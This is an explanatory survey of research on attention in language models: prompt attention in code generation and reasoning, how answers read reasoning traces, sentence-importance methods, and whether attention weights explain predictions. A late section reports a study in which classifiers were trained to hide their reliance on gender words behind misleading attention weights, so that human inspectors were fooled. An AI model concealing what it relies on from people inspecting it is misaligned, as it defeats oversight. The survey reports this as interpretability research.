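If reasoning fails because the model neglects the prompt, making the prompt more influential should help. *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (Tian and Zhang, 2024) introduced a method for this after finding that the prompt's share of attention fell as five code-writing models generated more code. Incorrect programs averaged 622 tokens, against 390 for correct ones. But the prompt's share could fall simply because there is more text to attend to, and incorrect programs could be longer because their tasks were harder.

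Their method runs the model twice for each new token, once with the normal prompt and once with the chosen part of it masked. Each run gives every candidate token a score, which the model would normally convert into a probability. The method combines the two scores as

new score = ω × score with the text + (1 − ω) × score without it.

Suppose a candidate scores 3 when the phrase "uppercase vowels" is visible and 1 when it is masked. With ω = 1.5, the new score is 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 4, so the phrase now adds 3 points instead of 2. The method changes only these final scores, not the model's attention weights.

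DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's success rate on a set of Python tasks rose from 75.6% to 88.5%, the largest gain in the study. However, when a task came with a test case, the method was used only if the model's first program failed that test. Some of the gain may therefore come from having a second attempt.

*Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Tian and Zhang, 2025) adapts this method to reasoning. The model alternates between writing a short plan for the next step and carrying it out. The method strengthens the influence of the original question while the model writes a plan, and of both the question and the current plan while it carries out the step. The steering is stronger when the model is less confident. Its strength is ω times the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of each generated token in the step. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.11ω, while 0.9,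 0.9 and 0.3 give 1.85ω, so the one uncertain token increases the strength by two-thirds.

The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy on a selection of difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) rose 15.39 percentage points, from 35.09% with an ordinary chain of thought to 50.48%. Part of this gain probably comes from planning or revisiting the question. Three other methods that make the model plan, search through several solutions or reread the question raised its accuracy by 2.9 to 6.2 points without steering.

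Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on two other models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, BBH | Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | Phi-4-mini, BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 77.03 | 49.45 | 84.53 | 60.51 |
| Alternating plans and steps, no steering | 79.01 | 52.77 | 78.77 | 57.44 |
| With fixed steering towards the question | 80.13 | 53.64 | 84.32 | 60.80 |
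| Full method | 83.93 | 58.53 | 88.02 | 62.42 |

Steering accounts for 5.8 of the 9.1 points Llama-3.1-8B gained on BBH. In Phi-4-mini, alternating plans and steps lowered accuracy, but steering more than made up for the loss. Steering towards the question alone had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that much of its gain from steering depends on including the current plan or varying the steering strength.

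These gains don't show that lost attention caused the original errors. The main version of the method doesn't alter attention weights, and making the question more influential could help even if attention to it had never fallen. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that does reweight attention in selected heads of an older Llama model. It beat an ordinary chain of thought by 2.0 to 2.8 points, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the steering from that of the planning. All these tests also measure whether the final answer is correct, not whether the model obeys constraints on how to write it.

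### Restating the question

Reasoning models often begin their traces by restating the question. Hao, Li and colleagues call this an echo of the prompt in *Echoes as Anchors* (ICLR 2026). They trained a small classifier to detect echoes and found them in 71% to 86% of the GSM8K traces of three models. They propose that an echo refocuses attention by giving later steps a nearby copy of the question.

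For one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they measured how much attention the tokens of the trace give to the original question and to the opening of the trace. The opening was as long as the detected echo. In layers 7 to 18, the average shares were:

| Attention from the trace to | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The original question | 12.17% | 11.51% |
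| The opening of the trace | 14.45% | 11.58% |

Correct and wrong traces differ mainly in attention to the opening. Shorter traces would raise the shares of attention on both the opening and the original question, so length alone doesn't easily explain why only attention to the opening differs much. At 22 of the first 32 positions in the trace, attention to the question was significantly higher in wrong traces than in correct ones. A low share of attention on the question is therefore not a reliable sign that a model has neglected the problem.

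However, the link between echoes and this attention pattern is weak. Among correct traces, the last layer gave 13.7% of its attention to the opening if the trace contained an echo and 13.3% if it didn't. Among wrong traces, the shares were 10.5% and 9.9%. Attention to the opening varied far more with whether the answer was correct than with whether the model had restated the question. Easier problems could lead to both correct answers and more attention to the opening. The detected echoes averaged 219 tokens, longer than most GSM8K questions, so they may include some of the first reasoning steps.

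Hao and colleagues also tested the effect of looking back at the question. They took failed traces without an echo, cut them in half and let the model continue, either directly or after the words "now I need to look back at the question again:". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B corrected 15.9% of its errors when it continued directly and 26.2% with the added words. Qwen3-8B improved from 21.3% to 29.3%, while Qwen3-8B-Base, a version not trained in reasoning, stayed at 10.6%.

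Because both continuations started from the same text, the added words must have caused the difference. But they could have worked by making the model check its solution, in which case a phrase such as "now I need to check my work" might have helped as much. The experiment also included only failed traces, so it can't show how often the interruption would spoil a correct one. In a separate test on harder math problems, adding a reminder and a full copy of the question worked better than adding generic words such as "So" and "Hmm". This suggests the content of the added text matters, at least when the model receives the whole question again.

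Restating the question can help even if the model never stopped attending to the original. The causal mask prevents early words in the question from attending to later ones, but every word of a copy can attend to the whole original. The copy may therefore contain a better representation of the problem.

### Models that refuse to skip their reasoning

Some instructions concern the reasoning itself. In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to make reasoning models answer immediately by filling in their reasoning trace with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The models often started reasoning anyway, especially on hard problems. Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 97.7% of GSM8K problems but on only 40% of problems from AIME 2024, a difficult math competition.

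The researchers measured attention from the last token of the input, before the model had generated anything. They excluded the first three tokens because these act as attention sinks, rescaled the remaining weights, and averaged them over heads and over layers 21 to 30.

| Model | Question, reasoning skipped | Question, reasoning resumed | Pre-filled thought, reasoning skipped | Pre-filled thought, reasoning resumed |
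|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 11.9% | 14.8% | 66.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.8% | 25.5% | 40.4% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14.4% | 18.8% | 51.0% | 44.2% |

All three models attended more to the question and less to the pre-filled thought when they were about to resume reasoning. The attention sink and the length of the later reasoning can't explain this, but the length of the question might. The pre-filled thought is always the same length, so a longer question would receive a larger share of attention even if attention were spread evenly. If harder problems have longer questions, that would produce the same pattern.

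Zhu and colleagues tested whether attention to the question makes the models resume reasoning. They let the model process the whole prompt normally, then blocked attention from newly generated tokens to the question by setting it to zero and rescaling the remaining weights. With attention blocked, the models answered immediately on 14% to 26% of the GSM8K problems where they had previously resumed reasoning. The figure was 4% to 7% on MATH500, a harder set of problems, and zero on AIME 2024. Attention to the question therefore sometimes contributes to whether the models resume reasoning, but in most cases they resumed without it.

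After the block, the models still solved 54 of the 111 GSM8K and MATH500 problems on which they switched to answering immediately, even though no generated token could attend to the question. Information about the question must have reached the answer through other tokens, such as those of the pre-filled thought, which had attended to the question while the model processed the prompt. Accuracy was still lower than when the models reasoned normally. These answers had lost both direct access to the question and the reasoning steps, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two losses.

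## Which parts of its reasoning does a model read when it answers?

When a reasoning model writes its final answer, it can attend to the question, the whole reasoning trace and the answer so far. The trace is usually the longest of these and often contains wrong turns, checks and several versions of the same calculation. If the model attends more to certain steps as it answers, it may be relying on them. But it might need only the last line of the trace, which already states the result.

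### How much attention the trace receives

*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined three small models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output: a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and two Qwen models with 7 and 1.5 billion. The researchers first made the models skip the reasoning trace, using the same pre-filled thought as Zhu and colleagues. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 94.1% to 77.5% in the Llama model, from 95.4% to 84.8% in the larger Qwen model and from 95.6% to 86.8% in the smaller one. They excluded responses that ran too long or lacked a properly formatted answer, so these accuracies probably come from the easier problems.

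For 100 responses per model, the paper averages the attention rows of all answer tokens over heads and layers, then adds up the weights for each segment. The reasoning trace receives a substantial share, the answer's earlier tokens receive more, and the question receives little. The paper plots these shares without giving numbers or an even-attention baseline, so they are weak evidence that the model attends disproportionately to the trace.

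In these averages, the markers around the trace received almost no attention, even in the Llama model for which *ThinkLess* reports attention shifting towards them. The two results may be compatible, because an average over all layers can hide a shift that occurs only in the deeper ones. The heatmaps in *ThinkLess* cover only one GSM8K problem, which may not be typical.

*ThinkLess* offers a second argument that the marker summarizes the reasoning. It inserted the marker after every 16 tokens of a trace and compared the marker's last-layer vectors. Neighboring vectors had a similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. But the vectors all come from the same marker, so they would probably be similar whatever the trace contained. Comparing them with the marker's vectors from unrelated problems would show how much of the similarity comes from the reasoning.

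### Heads that follow the trace in order

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the heads by how much attention they direct from the answer to the trace. Most of the top ten were in the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16 of 32 in the Llama model. A few early heads also ranked high, but they spread their attention almost evenly, so their high rank mostly reflects the length of the trace.

The middle-layer heads, by contrast, attended to the beginning of the trace as the answer began, and their attention moved forward through the trace as the answer continued. This appears as a diagonal line in an attention map. The line often ended near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had finished a solution and started to check it. Some maps had several parallel lines, which the researchers interpret as the model following more than one solution path.

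A simpler explanation is that these models usually restate the solution step by step in their answer. A head that attends to the passage matching the current step would then produce a diagonal line, and a second line if the trace contains the same calculation twice. The top ten heads overlapped little with the strongest induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, or the strongest retrieval heads, which copy facts from long texts. That makes word-for-word copying less likely, but the heads could still be matching paraphrases.

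Such heads may help locate mistakes. When simplifying an expression whose correct answer was 6r² − 4r − 24, the smallest model dropped the constant term after writing "C is 0" in its trace. Averaged over all heads, attention went mostly to nearby words. But one middle-layer head attended about five times as strongly as the average to an earlier remark that 0r³ is 0 and can be ignored. The model may have applied this remark about the r³ term to the constant. The researchers inspected the attention map but did not test this explanation by blocking the head's attention to the remark.

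Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, turned the forward movement into a measure. For each answer token, they take the attention weights on the trace and rescale them to sum to 1. The attention centroid is the average position of this attention:

y = Σ (j/T) pⱼ,

where T is the number of tokens in the trace and pⱼ is the rescaled weight on its jth token. Suppose the trace has 100 tokens, and an answer token gives 70% of its trace attention to token 20 and 30% to token 80. Its centroid is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.38. No attention falls at that position, so the centroid can't identify the steps that the token attends to.

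It does avoid two earlier problems. The rescaling leaves out an attention sink at the start of the text, and a longer trace can't create a forward drift by itself, because evenly spread attention would give every answer token a centroid of about 0.5.

Chen and colleagues measured the attention centroid in the middle-to-late layers of three reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In correct GSM8K solutions, the centroid typically drifted from the beginning of the trace to the end as the answer progressed. Attention also kept returning to a few steps, such as the problem's constraints, the plan and the conclusion. The drift was less regular on MATH-500, where traces are longer and contain more detours.

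Three annotators then judged whether 200 randomly chosen solutions from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed this orderly pattern. The table leaves out the 3 solutions on which they disagreed.

| Solutions | Orderly reading | No orderly reading |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, correct | 159 | 12 |
| Random sample, incorrect | 3 | 23 |
| Balanced sample, correct | 48 | 2 |
| Balanced sample, incorrect | 4 | 46 |

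The association is strong, but disorderly reading predicts a wrong answer less reliably than the balanced sample suggests. In the random sample, 12 of the 35 solutions without the pattern were correct. The annotators sorted solutions into categories that combined the pattern with correctness, so they probably knew which answers were right, and this may have influenced how they judged unclear maps.

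### Does orderly reading cause correct answers?

A hard problem can lead both to a wrong answer and to a long trace with many false starts. The trace then contains no single solution for the answer to follow, so attention during the answer looks disorderly even if it played no part in the error. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions with equally long traces, or several solutions to the same problem, would have reduced this concern, but Chen and colleagues did neither.

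The researchers describe one failure that looks more like a reading error. The problem says that Grady gives away some of his red and blue cubes and that his friend Gage "had" 10 red and 12 blue ones. In the trace, the model went back and forth over whether Gage had these cubes before or after the gift, then settled on before, which gives the correct total of 35. But its answer treated them as the number after the gift. The answer's centroid jumped around within one region of the trace instead of moving steadily forward. The researchers say such cases are rare, so most wrong answers probably come from errors already in the trace.

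Chen and colleagues tried to improve how a model reads its reasoning by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's activations as it generates text. The vector is usually the average activations of correct solutions minus those of incorrect ones. Chen and colleagues computed it the same way but selected the solutions by how orderly the model's attention was. From 875 correct and 875 incorrect solutions, they dropped the correct ones with the least orderly attention and the incorrect ones with the most orderly attention, leaving 700 of each.

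The largest gain on the three main problem sets was 2.6 percentage points, from 85.8% to 88.4%, for the Llama model on GSM8K. But the same technique reached 87.5% without selecting solutions by their attention. Across all 27 combinations of model, problem set and steering technique, the new method beat ordinary steering by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Unlike ordinary steering, it also used separate vectors for the trace and the answer, so even this difference may not come from the selection.

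Steering only the answer is a better test of reading because the reasoning trace doesn't change. This raised the Llama model's GSM8K accuracy by 0.8 points, to 86.6%, a gain of about 11 problems out of 1,319, which random sampling could easily produce. The steering vector can also contain any other difference between correct and incorrect solutions. The model became slightly more confident under full steering, but the paper doesn't report whether its attention became more orderly. Orderly reading is therefore a good sign that an answer is correct, but the evidence that it causes correct answers is weak.

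### Transferring an answer between traces

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether the answer depends on the trace. They used activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two texts, copy the activations at one token from the first run into the second, and see how the output changes.

In one pair of texts, the model had to say whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides, and then the same for a hexagon. The researchers edited both traces to end with the same wording apart from the result. They then copied the activations of the result "5" from the pentagon trace to the position of "6" in the hexagon trace. If d is the model's score for "5" minus its score for "6" when it answers, the effect is

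(d after patching − d for hexagon) / (d for pentagon − d for hexagon).

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now favors "5" as strongly as it did for the pentagon. In this example, the effect reached about 0.5. If d had been 4 for the pentagon and −4 for the hexagon, an effect of 0.5 would bring d to 0, and the model would favor neither answer. The paper describes the intervention as highly effective at flipping answers but gives no flip rate. The patch replaced only one token, and the trace may also have stated the result elsewhere, so 0.5 could understate how much the answer depends on the trace.

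The same pattern held across the other question pairs, 22 to 67 per model. Patching the result in the trace worked in the earlier layers and lost its effect after the middle ones. From about that point on, patching the tokens just before the final answer worked instead. This suggests that the middle layers carry the result from the trace to the answer. The heads that follow the trace are in roughly the same layers, but the researchers did not test whether removing them stops the transfer.

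The effect was stronger when the result had the same format in the trace and the answer, which makes it easier to copy. The experiment is good evidence that models take the stated result from the end of their trace, but it doesn't show whether the answer also draws on the steps that led to it.

### Sentences that shape the rest of the trace

A sentence can matter even if the answer never attends to it, because it can change what the model writes next. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured sentence importance in three ways. The study used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten competition problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

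**Resampling.** The researchers cut the trace just before a sentence and let the model continue 100 times, then did the same from just after the sentence. From the first set, they kept only continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original, because otherwise the model might write the same thing again. The sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers, which is 0 if they are the same. If half of the continuations without the sentence end in 19 and half in 20, while 90% of those with it end in 19 and 10% in 20, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51.

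In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20. In sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal, which led to the correct answer, 19. This sentence had the highest importance in the trace. An older method, which stops the trace and makes the model answer immediately, doesn't detect that importance because sentence 13 only proposes the calculation and doesn't contain its result.

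Across all traces, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt were more important than calculations and recalled facts. The older method ranked calculations highest. Both findings make sense, because the model needs the latest result to answer immediately, but it will usually produce that result anyway once it has chosen the plan.

For each attention head, the researchers averaged the attention that each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. In some heads, which the researchers call receiver heads, a few sentences receive far more attention than the rest. The 16 strongest receiver heads tended to attend most to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. They attended most to plans, doubts and checks, and little to calculations.

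The researchers blocked attention to one sentence in every head and layer, and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. This measures direct effects, while resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences.

The three methods' results correlate only weakly. On average, a sentence's receiver-head score had a rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences under resampling and 0.19 under blocking. For pairs of sentences, the correlation between blocking and resampling was 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Bogdan and colleagues point out that the correlations were positive in nearly all traces, that resampling is noisy, and that the methods measure partly different things. These are fair points, and the relationship is probably real, but a correlation of 0.2 is too low to identify the important sentences in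 a particular trace from attention alone.

The methods agree better on which types of sentence matter, except for sentences that check earlier work. These received a lot of attention from receiver heads but had little effect on the final answer under resampling. Many checks only confirm a result, so the model can attend to them often even though they don't change the answer.

A sentence's position also affects its receiver-head score. Early sentences share attention with fewer others, while late ones are closer to the sentences that attend to them. These effects work in opposite directions but may not cancel out. The researchers found no sign that position explained their results, but their only correction for it was to ignore the nearest sentences.

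To test whether receiver heads matter, researchers removed heads while the model solved 32 problems. Its normal accuracy was 64.1%. Removing 128 of the 1,920 heads made no significant difference, whichever heads they chose. With 256 removed, accuracy fell to 48.8% for receiver heads and 52.7% for random heads from the same layers. With 512 removed, it fell to 27.7% and 37.3% respectively, a statistically significant difference. Receiver heads therefore seem more useful than other heads, but the gap only became clear once the researchers had removed more than a quarter of the model's heads.

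Some evidence also suggests that training a model to reason makes these heads more selective. The reasoning model's 16 strongest receiver heads gave the most favored sentences up to 1.8 times as much attention as those of a Qwen model without this training did on the same traces. But the researchers found no such difference with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so the effect may be specific to one model.

### Removing steps and measuring the effect

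Resampling takes a lot of computation because it generates hundreds of continuations per sentence. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduced AttriCoT, a method that takes less. It needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to text, not access to its attention weights. AttriCoT removes one sentence from the question or the trace, then runs the model once on the remaining text without generating anything new. The removed sentence's importance for a later sentence is the resulting drop in the later sentence's average log probability per token. If removing step 3 lowers that average from −0.2 to −0.9, step 3 has an importance of 0.7. The method can also remove several sentences at a time and fit a linear model to the results.

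To compare methods, Wei and colleagues removed the sentences that each one ranked highest, up to 20% of the preceding text, and measured how far the log probability of the later sentence fell. A higher total score means that the method found sentences with a greater effect. These are the scores on GSM8K, where "R1" marks models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output:

| Method | Llama-8B (R1) | Qwen-14B (R1) | Qwen3-8B (R1) | Qwen3-8B |
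|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Blocking attention, as in *Thought Anchors* | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Asking a language model to rank the sentences | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Blocking attention in one layer only | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

The second row and the last two rows show the best variant for each model. In the other tests, AttriCoT also beat full attention blocking in 15 of 16 combinations of model and problem set, although the two were almost tied on logic puzzles.

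AttriCoT has an advantage in this comparison because the test removes sentences and measures log probability, which is also how AttriCoT calculates its scores. Its lead of 3% to 19% over full attention blocking on GSM8K may therefore come more from the test than from being a better method. The much larger lead over the last two rows is harder to explain this way. The last row uses a shortcut that estimates the effect of blocking attention in a single layer, and its low scores suggest that measuring one layer misses much of a sentence's influence. None of the methods ranks sentences by their attention weights alone, so the comparison doesn't show how well those weights would do.

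The method also indicates how much the model relies on the question. At the start of the trace, sentences in the question were much more important than the average preceding sentence. Their relative importance then declined, but it rose again and peaked between about 50% and 80% of the way through the response. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model returns to the question to check its result. This would be evidence against the idea that a growing trace steadily draws the model away from the question. But the measure compares averages per sentence, so it also rises when the trace fills with sentences that no longer matter.

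In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether attention weights predict how much a single token influences the text that follows. They selected the 30% of heads in Qwen3-4B-Base that attend furthest back on average, and scored each token by the attention it receives from later tokens in these heads. High-scoring tokens were often part of definitions, intermediate results or decisions. On 70 math problems, they then replaced a token with other likely candidates, let the model continue, and compared the content words of the old and new continuations. Replacing high-scoring tokens changed the continuation more.

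This supports using attention as a rough guide to which tokens matter. But changing an intermediate result is likely to affect the rest of a solution more than changing a function word, regardless of how much attention either receives. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring tokens of the same kind, such as two numbers, would show whether attention adds any information beyond the kind of token.

### Deleting steps that receive little attention

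If attention shows which steps a model still needs, deleting the steps with the least attention should do no harm. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Think Clearly*, did this while the model was still reasoning. Their method repeats the following steps, usually after every 200 tokens:

1. Insert a prompt telling the model that its time is up and that it should summarize, followed by the marker that ends the trace.
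2. Record how much attention this marker gives to each token of the trace, separately for each head and layer.
3. Divide the trace into steps at words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", and rank the steps by their average attention.
4. Delete the stored keys and values of a fixed number of tokens, starting with the lowest-ranked step, so that later tokens can no longer attend to them.
5. Remove the inserted prompt and let the model continue.

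The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on six sets of math problems rose from 57.9% to 63.4%, and that of the Llama model rose from 52.6% to 55.9%. The largest gains came from small sets of competition problems. For the Qwen model, Choi and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing what to delete. Converted from percentages, the numbers of problems solved were:

| Tokens deleted | AIME 2024 (of 30) | AIME 2025 (of 30) |
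|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 7 |
| Random tokens | 11 | 10 |
| Tokens with the least accumulated attention | 12 | 8 |
| Steps with the least attention from the end marker | 14 | 11 |

Deleting low-attention steps worked best, raising the total number of problems solved from 18 to 25, but random deletion also raised it to 21. With so few problems, the difference of four between the two methods could be chance. Choosing individual tokens by their accumulated attention was no better than choosing them at random. Some of the benefit may also come from the limit of 8,192 tokens per response. Without deletion, the model stored about 7,100 tokens on average for these problems, so it probably ran out of room on many of them, and any change that shortened its reasoning could have helped.

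A second experiment removed much more of the trace. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42.6% of the MATH-500 problems with its full trace available. When it could store only half as many tokens, it solved 40.2% if the method used attention scores to choose which tokens to keep, and 39.4% if it kept the earliest and most recent ones. With a quarter of the tokens, the figures were 36.0% and 35.4%. Removing half of the trace therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but choosing tokens by attention score was barely better than using a rule that ignores attention.

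*ThinkLess* skipped the trace entirely by inserting the end marker right after the start marker and adding a short instruction about the answer's format. Averaged over four sets of questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 62.9% correctly, compared with 62.3% with a trace, and used 394 tokens instead of 2,189. But accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4 to 5 points in all three models tested. The models did better without a trace on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions where full traces averaged more than 5,000 tokens and some probably exceeded the limit of about 8,000. The models could still reason in their answers, which averaged more than 200 tokens even on GSM8K. Because the experiment removed the whole trace, it can't show whether attention identifies which steps are dispensable.

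A step may have been important even if deleting it does no harm. In Choi and colleagues' method, the model writes up to 200 more tokens before each deletion, and these tokens can attend to the step and store information from it. Their keys and values remain in memory after the step is deleted. A plan such as "convert the number to decimal" may therefore receive little attention once the conversion is finished, and the method can then delete it without harm, even though the whole solution depended on it.

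## Do attention weights show what the model used?

In the experiments on reasoning traces, attention weights agreed only loosely with the effects of removing or blocking text (in *Thought Anchors*, the correlation was about 0.2). Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether a high weight means the output depended on a token, and whether a low weight means it did not. The first experiments on this question used small text classifiers with a single attention layer just before the output, where attention weights should be easiest to interpret.

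### Different weights, same prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly studied bidirectional LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. The attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive.

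They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. In the LSTMs, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Gradients agreed considerably better with the effect of deleting words one at a time.

If attention weights show what the model used, different weights should also lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace tested this by changing only the weights and keeping the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized the word "waste", and the model's score was 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. They found other weights that emphasized "was" instead and also gave 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006. For many texts, they could find weights almost as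 different from the original as possible that moved the output by no more than 0.01. They argue that a picture highlighting "waste" is misleading because an equally valid picture would highlight "was".

One exception was recognizing diabetes from hospital notes, where moving the attention substantially changed many of the positive predictions, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

Part of the result can be explained by the LSTM mixing information between words. Suppose that the vectors for "waste" and "was" both carry the review's negative sentiment, and each alone would give a score of −2. Their weighted average is then −2 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing, and their results support it. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the average correlation between attention weights and gradients rose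 to between 0.48 and 0.84.

### Removing the highest weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a classifier's highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the decision changed. Their main networks assigned a topic to a question or a rating to a review, with attention weights on whole sentences. Setting the top sentence's weight to zero changed the decision in only 9% to 14% of cases, depending on the dataset.

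The model may still have used the top sentence. A question about sports may contain several sentences that each identify the topic, so removing one makes no difference. The top sentence also mattered more than a randomly chosen one. In 8.7% of cases on one dataset, removing only the top sentence changed the decision but removing only the random one did not. The reverse happened in 1.3% of cases.

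A second test avoids some of the trouble with redundancy. Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision changed, then repeated the test using gradients to set the order. In every network that mixed information between words before the attention layer, cases where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered cases where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In networks without such mixing, attention generally did as well as gradients or better. Attention weights were therefore a noisy guide to importance, and much of the noise came from mixing.

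### Which alternative weights count?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that nobody had shown that a trained model would produce Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. A model learns to produce attention weights as the rest of the network trains. Choosing new weights separately for each text, independently of the network, leaves enormous freedom because an average IMDb film review has 179 weights and the output is a single number.

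"Attention is not not Explanation" first replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so those tasks can't show whether attention explains a model's predictions. The paper then trained the same network from eight random starting points. The weights stayed similar across runs for some datasets, but for negative diabetes cases they varied a lot, even though the training wasn't designed to change them.

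Another test used fixed attention weights in a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights pick out useful words, this network should do well. The table shows F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy and reach 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
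| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial LSTM in the last row is a complete network that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. Its weights were much less useful to the simple network than the original's, except on the anemia dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention weights capture something real about which words matter.

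That is a good argument against calling the weights arbitrary. But a word can be useful for a task even if a particular model didn't use it. The adversarial LSTM may also have moved information to unusual positions. Its weights would then be right for its own vectors but useless in a network that processes each word in isolation.

The adversarial training also partly confirmed the original concern. On IMDb, an adversarial LSTM was as accurate as the original (0.906 against 0.902) with clearly different weights, which diverged by 0.405 on a scale from 0 to 0.69. The differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace found when they treated each text separately, but a trained model produced them. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that such a network must also copy the original's mistakes, which restricts the search, so other alternatives may exist. It adds that a large divergence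 could just mean that the network has found a second legitimate explanation. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training did not produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The two sides also used "explanation" differently. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one matches the process that produced the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative weights are a problem for anyone who wants a single faithful explanation, but not for someone who only wants a plausible one, since several explanations can be plausible at once. Claims that reasoning steps focus a model on the question require a faithful explanation.

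### Models trained to hide what they use

A developer could also want the weights to mislead. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to put little attention on certain words while still using them. They added a penalty of −λ log(1 − m) to the training objective, where m is the total attention weight on those words and λ sets the penalty's strength. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when m is 0.5 and 0.01 when m is 0.01.

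One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue. BERT, an early transformer, was right 97.2% of the time and put 13.9% of its attention on words such as "she" and "Mr." When training penalized attention to these words, that share fell to 0.01% and accuracy stayed at 97.2%. A model trained without gender words reached 95.0%, so the penalized model must still have used them. The accuracy gap was larger when the task was to identify a person's gender, with labels that came from the pronouns. The penalty cut attention to the pronouns from 80.8% to less than 0.001%, but accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.9%. Without pronouns, accuracy was 72.8%.

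Pruthi and colleagues found that networks got around the penalty in two ways. An LSTM passed information from the pronouns to neighboring words before the attention layer. It still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases after the researchers set its attention to the pronouns to zero. A simpler network that can't pass information between words gave the pronouns longer vectors, which made up for their tiny weights. When the researchers cut off its attention to the pronouns, its accuracy fell to about 50%.

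Three graduate students then looked at biographies with the most-attended words highlighted. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original weights, and none when they saw the manipulated weights.

The experiment shows that a very low attention weight does not rule out a strong influence. It doesn't show that models hide information without being trained to, but mixing between tokens and differences in vector length also occur in ordinary transformers.

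### Weight times value

As in the toy row, the size of a token's contribution is its attention weight times the length of its value vector. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 therefore contributes more than 50 times as much as one with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.01.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured this product in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had found that BERT puts a lot of attention on the marker that separates two passages, but the marker's contribution was small after accounting for vector length. The more attention a head gave the marker, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words there was almost no correlation (−0.06). BERT also gave frequent words shorter vectors without giving them less attention, so attention weights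 alone make words such as "the" look more influential than they are.

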